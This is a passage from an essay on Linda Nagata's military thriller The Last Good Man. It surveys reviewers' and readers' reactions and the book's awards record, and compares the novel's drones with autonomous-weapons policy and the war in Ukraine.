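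The story keeps a human being both in the loop and on the battlefield. *The Last Good Man* removes that person in stages, and the reviewer for Barnes & Noble found pilots thousands of miles away frightening but weapons with no operator even more so. Karin's job also depends on communications that an enemy could jam, which helps to explain why armies want autonomy. Nagata said it was "hugely important" that the lines of communication be reliable and secure. Without them, a soldier loses an adviser, but a remotely piloted drone has no pilot at all.

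The interviewer asked whether distance would make people treat war as a game. Nagata thought a drone pilot's reaction probably had more to do with personality and the attitude of the unit than with distance. She also questioned the word "desensitization". She said that society asks soldiers to kill and to live with it for the rest of their lives, and that the US Army had looked into treatments given right after combat to reduce later trauma. She didn't think this counted as desensitization, but could see how someone might. She was more definite that society's indifference to the remote wars fought on its behalf "should be a major concern". True's worry about an invasion with no grieving parents extends that concern from pilots to robots.

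In 2015 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reprinted the story in *War Stories from the Future*, an anthology meant to help military and policy readers think about coming conflicts.

### The rules and the weapons in 2026

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The version issued in January 2023 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define "appropriate". American officials say the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and that judgment doesn't have to mean manual control. A commander can exercise it by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon whose behaviour is well understood. The directive therefore doesn't require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does.

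The directive does require realistic testing, and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some weapons are exempt from that review, including supervised systems that defend bases or ships against attacks too fast for a person to handle. Drones that defend against other drones, like those over Nagata's Iraq, could come close to that exemption, but a swarm that hunts people would need the full review. The directive is an instruction to the Defense Department, so it wouldn't directly bind a company like ReqOp working for a private client such as Atwan.

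Ukraine has supplied the largest real test of how much autonomy is useful in combat. At first, pilots steered most of its small attack drones all the way to the target by video feed. Russian jamming often cut the link in the last stretch, so engineers added software for that part of the flight. The pilot chooses a target on the screen, and the drone locks on and finishes the attack even if it loses the signal. Kateryna Bondar reported for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the hit rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

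A person is involved in such an attack only until the drone locks onto its target. After that, nobody may be able to stop it if a child runs into the street. By September 2025 Ukrainian units were also using small swarms, typically of three drones, in which soldiers chose the target and software determined which drone would strike and when. These swarms are much less autonomous than the secret programmes in the novel. Drones have become more autonomous because radio links break, more than because anyone wants to remove soldiers' consciences from the decision, and Nagata had identified the weakness of those links in 2014.

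International rules have moved more slowly. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 they adopted eleven nonbinding guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. In 2023 they told a group of experts to settle on the elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026.

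The group's working draft covers weapons that can select and attack a target without human intervention, and it calls for human judgment and control suited to the context, a phrase almost as flexible as the American one. The group works by consensus, so one determined government can block it. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. The experts' task was to agree on elements, not to write a treaty, so even if they had succeeded completely, governments would still have had to negotiate binding rules. Those rules would bind governments, which would then have to impose them on the companies they license. Helm's company works for customers in places where no government can impose them.

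## What reviewers and readers made of it

Most professional reviewers of *The Last Good Man* paid more attention to what soldiers will do once machines fight better than they can than to who approves a machine's attack. Publishers Weekly raised this first, on 1 May 2017, seven weeks before publication. In a one-paragraph review, the magazine called the novel's robots a glimpse of the probable roles, "or obsolescence", of human soldiers, and doubted that readers would finish the book believing in a peaceful future. It gave the book a star, which it gives to books it considers outstanding.

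Jerry Lenaburg reviewed the novel for the New York Journal of Books the day before it came out. He wondered whether war by remote control would make conflicts easier to start, and whether people would have any role in them other than as operators and software engineers. He answered neither question and praised Nagata for leaving them to the reader.

Letson came closest to an answer in the September issue of *Locus*, the science fiction trade magazine. True and Lincoln both accept a soldier's code of professionalism, loyalty, service and sacrifice, and in Letson's reading the new machines leave less and less room for their skills or the code. He also thought the book showed how strongly soldiers remain bound to one another, even when they end up on opposite sides.

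Liptak's July review for The Verge focused more on governments' loss of their monopoly on force. He disclosed that he had published a story by Nagata in his anthology, *War Stories: New Military Science Fiction*. The Barnes & Noble blog had a more direct interest, since the company sold the book and the review included links to buy it. But its reviewer, Paul Weimer, also listed the novel among his favourite books of 2017 in a year-end post, so the praise was probably sincere.

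The endorsements are advertising and should be weighed separately from the reviews. *Cover Reveal* (Nagata, 2017) quoted two fellow novelists more than two months before publication. Steven Gould had asked for an advance copy, warned Nagata that he might not get to it, and then read half of it in one night. Vonda McIntyre called the book "compelling and subversive". By launch day Nagata had a third endorsement, from Greg Bear, which *Now Available* (Nagata, 2017) printed alongside extracts from the reviews. Novelists who dislike an advance copy usually keep quiet, so the endorsements show that Nagata's colleagues respected her but are a poor guide to the book's faults.

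On 14 August Nagata wrote that she had wanted a couple more professional reviews, "but those didn't materialize", and that she was not sure what else she could do for publicity. Letson's review, the most thorough, came out in September.

Ordinary readers were mostly enthusiastic. In *Still here…*, Nagata (2017) described the early reader reviews on Amazon and Goodreads as "terrific", except for a one-star review from a customer who thought the ebook cost too much for its size in kilobytes. Many of the longer reader reviews come from NetGalley, a site where publishers give away advance copies in the hope of getting reviews, and some of those readers were careless. One who praised the depth of the characters also mistook True and Lincoln for a married couple and placed the company in California instead of Washington state.

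### The moral questions

The sharpest disagreement is about how well the novel explores the questions it raises. Letson called it "a thinking-reader's future-military scenario" in which every thrill comes with a reminder of its consequences. The programmer Yevgeniy Brikman gave it four out of five in a November 2025 review, but he thought it briefly raised the questions of whether robots should be allowed to kill and whether people can trust AI with decisions about human lives, then dropped both for "more action and shooting".

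The Spanish-language reader on NetGalley had made much the same complaint years earlier, and recommended the nonfiction book *Wired for War* instead to anyone interested in military robots. But another NetGalley reader wrote that the novel returns to the question of robotic warfare in several ways. This reader had never thought much about robotic warfare and would probably have favoured it, but came away far less certain.

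Much in the published extracts supports Letson. True's three imagined futures are a serious attempt to work out where the technology leads, and another passage says that "autonomous warfare will not be bloodless" and that repercussions are inevitable. Those repercussions come after the rescue, when drones attack ReqOp's headquarters. All of this concerns the consequences of robotic war and who bears them, the subject Letson cared about.

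Brikman was asking whether a machine should be allowed to kill without approval. No reviewer describes a scene in which a character has to make that decision or two characters argue about it, so he and the Spanish-language reader are probably right on that narrower question. Lenaburg may have noticed the same thing and liked it, since he thought good science fiction should leave readers with large questions.

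### Full people or military types

Liptak found the characters "well-rounded" and Lenaburg found them "complex and believable". Browning, at LitStack, said that even the minor characters are more nuanced than readers expect from a book about fighting and explosions. One NetGalley reader admired Nagata's sympathy for several characters whom another novelist would have made villains.

Brikman thought the characters showed occasional depth but were mostly "pretty standard military tropes". The Spanish-language reader wanted to know how Lincoln's injuries, which left him with a prosthetic hand and eye, had changed his dealings with other people, and complained that the book labels him unfit for combat and goes no further. Letson gave the injuries more weight, as an early sign that this would not be an ordinary adventure, because they confine Lincoln, the boss, to planning and administration.

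True is harder to dismiss as a type. She has been married a long time, and her husband doubts that learning more about Diego's death will ease the pain. A reader at Worlds Without End admired how she can be brutal and dispassionate in action without losing her humanity. Browning thought it brave to build the book around an older woman who acknowledges her limits, and the novelist Carver called it a gamble.

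A female veteran on NetGalley was disappointed for almost the opposite reason. She had hoped the book would push the boundaries for a female lead, but after the rescue it seemed to her to focus on True as a mother, and she has no children herself. Both reactions make sense because a woman of True's age is a rare lead for a military thriller, while a mother's grief for her son is one of the most familiar motives for a female character.

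### "An airport novel"

Weimer wrote that the book was "much more of an airport novel" than Nagata's award-winning science fiction. He meant this partly as a recommendation, since he also praised its pace. He thought the characters and the questions about what war means, especially for people in poor countries, made it more than a thrill ride. Nagata called it a crossover between science fiction and the thriller.

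The Spanish-language reader was harsher and called the science fiction stage dressing, asking whether the story would make sense without the invented technology. Much of it would. The mystery hardly needs the technology, since a rescue that turns up an old secret, a renegade officer and a mother who wants the truth could all appear in a thriller set in the 1990s. But without the robots, True would still be an army pilot, and a company as small as ReqOp could not fight the way it does.

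Readers also differed over how much detail about equipment they could take. Browning warned that the opening is "a bit of a test of names and equipment", though she found the effort worthwhile later. Three hours into the fourteen-hour audiobook, Finn realised that the first mission was still going on and that he was enjoying the detailed account of its planning.

### Sympathy for mercenaries

Finn's reaction is also the best test of whether the novel can win over a reader who detests its heroes' profession. When he started it in 2019, he had a low opinion of PMCs, thought it criminal for the United States to carry out attacks in countries it was not at war with, and doubted that he would sympathise with anyone in the book.

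True won Finn over. He liked her as a mature soldier and as a mother, and he believed she wanted the truth rather than comfort or revenge. That may be a little generous, since Publishers Weekly reports that she and Lincoln quarrel over how to bring the culprits to justice. Finn never says he changed his mind about the industry, and he could sympathise with True without approving of her employer.

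Nagata also makes it easy for Finn to sympathize with ReqOp, because a reader who wants the company to turn down its first job has to accept leaving Fatima with her kidnappers. A novel that opened with ReqOp guarding a mine for a dictator would have tested his sympathy much more.

### Ukraine and the claim of prescience

Brikman called the novel "fairly prescient" because so much of the war in Ukraine since 2022 has involved technology like the book's, especially drones. The resemblance is real, but much of that technology was in use before Nagata published. Weimer's review, from the spring of 2017, mentions the Reaper, a large armed drone flown by a remote pilot, the RQ-11, a small scouting drone that a soldier launches by hand, and the Islamic State group's own drones. Azerbaijan had also used exploding drones that dive into their targets during fighting in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2016.

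Nagata was more accurate about how people and software share control. According to the Worlds Without End reader, distant human controllers guide most of the machines in the book, and only the most advanced, still in development, kill without a human decision. This fairly describes the war in Ukraine, where soldiers still choose most targets and software increasingly completes the attack. In 2017, Lenaburg praised her for extrapolating from projects already under way in military laboratories. By 2019, Finn thought many of the robots' physical features were available and that AI and swarms were catching up fast.

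Other parts of the forecast look weaker. ReqOp's larger drones cost millions of dollars each, while Ukraine relies on huge numbers of cheap ones, and national armies do most of the flying. Insect-sized killer robots have no known role in the war.

Brikman also contrasts the book with Nagata's Red trilogy, in which future combat depends on human soldiers with robotic exoskeletons and brain implants. He now finds *The Last Good Man* the likelier and more frightening prediction. But Nagata published both forecasts within about four years, which improved the odds that one would look accurate later. She foresaw the direction of military technology well, mostly by paying close attention to what engineers were already building.

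### Awards and scholarship

The novel won no awards. Locus (2018) included it among the 28 science fiction novels on the magazine's recommended reading list for 2017, which was chosen by its editors, reviewers and other professionals, including Letson. It appears to be the only one of the 28 published by its author's own imprint. *The Last Good Man* did not reach the top ten science fiction novels in the magazine's annual readers' poll, all of which were on the recommended list (Science Fiction Awards Database, *Locus Awards 2018*).

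The website Author Wars lists a Locus poll nomination for the novel, but gives the year as "0000" and no finishing position. The novel may have finished below tenth in 2018. The awards database's page on Nagata records low finishes for some of her earlier books, such as 28th for *Deception Well*, but nothing for this one, so the nomination is unconfirmed.

Award voters clearly knew Nagata's work that year. Her short story "The Martian Obelisk", published a month after the novel, won the Locus Award and reached the Hugo shortlist. The story was free to read online, which must have helped. But price can't explain why the novel missed the Nebula shortlist, because Nagata had given SFWA members a free ebook. In December 2017 she noted that her work had not made any of the big year-end lists, such as those of The New York Times and NPR, and joked that this was because those outlets never read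 it.

Scholars and military analysts seem not to have written about the novel. The longest treatment in a reference work is one sentence in the SF Encyclopedia's *Nagata, Linda*, by the critic John Clute, who describes True's "increasingly compromised involvement" in the conflicts of the near future. His summary is darker than most reviewers' summaries. Clute also thinks that Nagata tends to overplot a little but is extremely good at using science fiction to expose what is wrong with the present.

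Scholars write about fiction of this kind. In *Out of the Loop*, an essay in the literary journal *FRAME*, Schotland argues that stories can help lawyers and officials think about autonomous weapons and civilian deaths. Her examples are two short stories from 2014, Peter Watts's "Collateral" and Ken Liu's "In the Loop".

In Watts's "Collateral", a Canadian soldier whom the army rebuilt as a cyborg kills eight students in a fishing boat. The army blames a systems failure, then operates on her brain so that she can hit targets 600 milliseconds faster. The operation also seems to remove her conscience. Schotland uses the killings to ask who is legally responsible when an army can describe a massacre as a malfunction. The story suits that purpose because everything in it follows from one wrongful attack. *The Last Good Man* spreads its concerns over a long plot and a family mystery, which makes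 it harder to use as a case study and may be one reason scholars have overlooked it.
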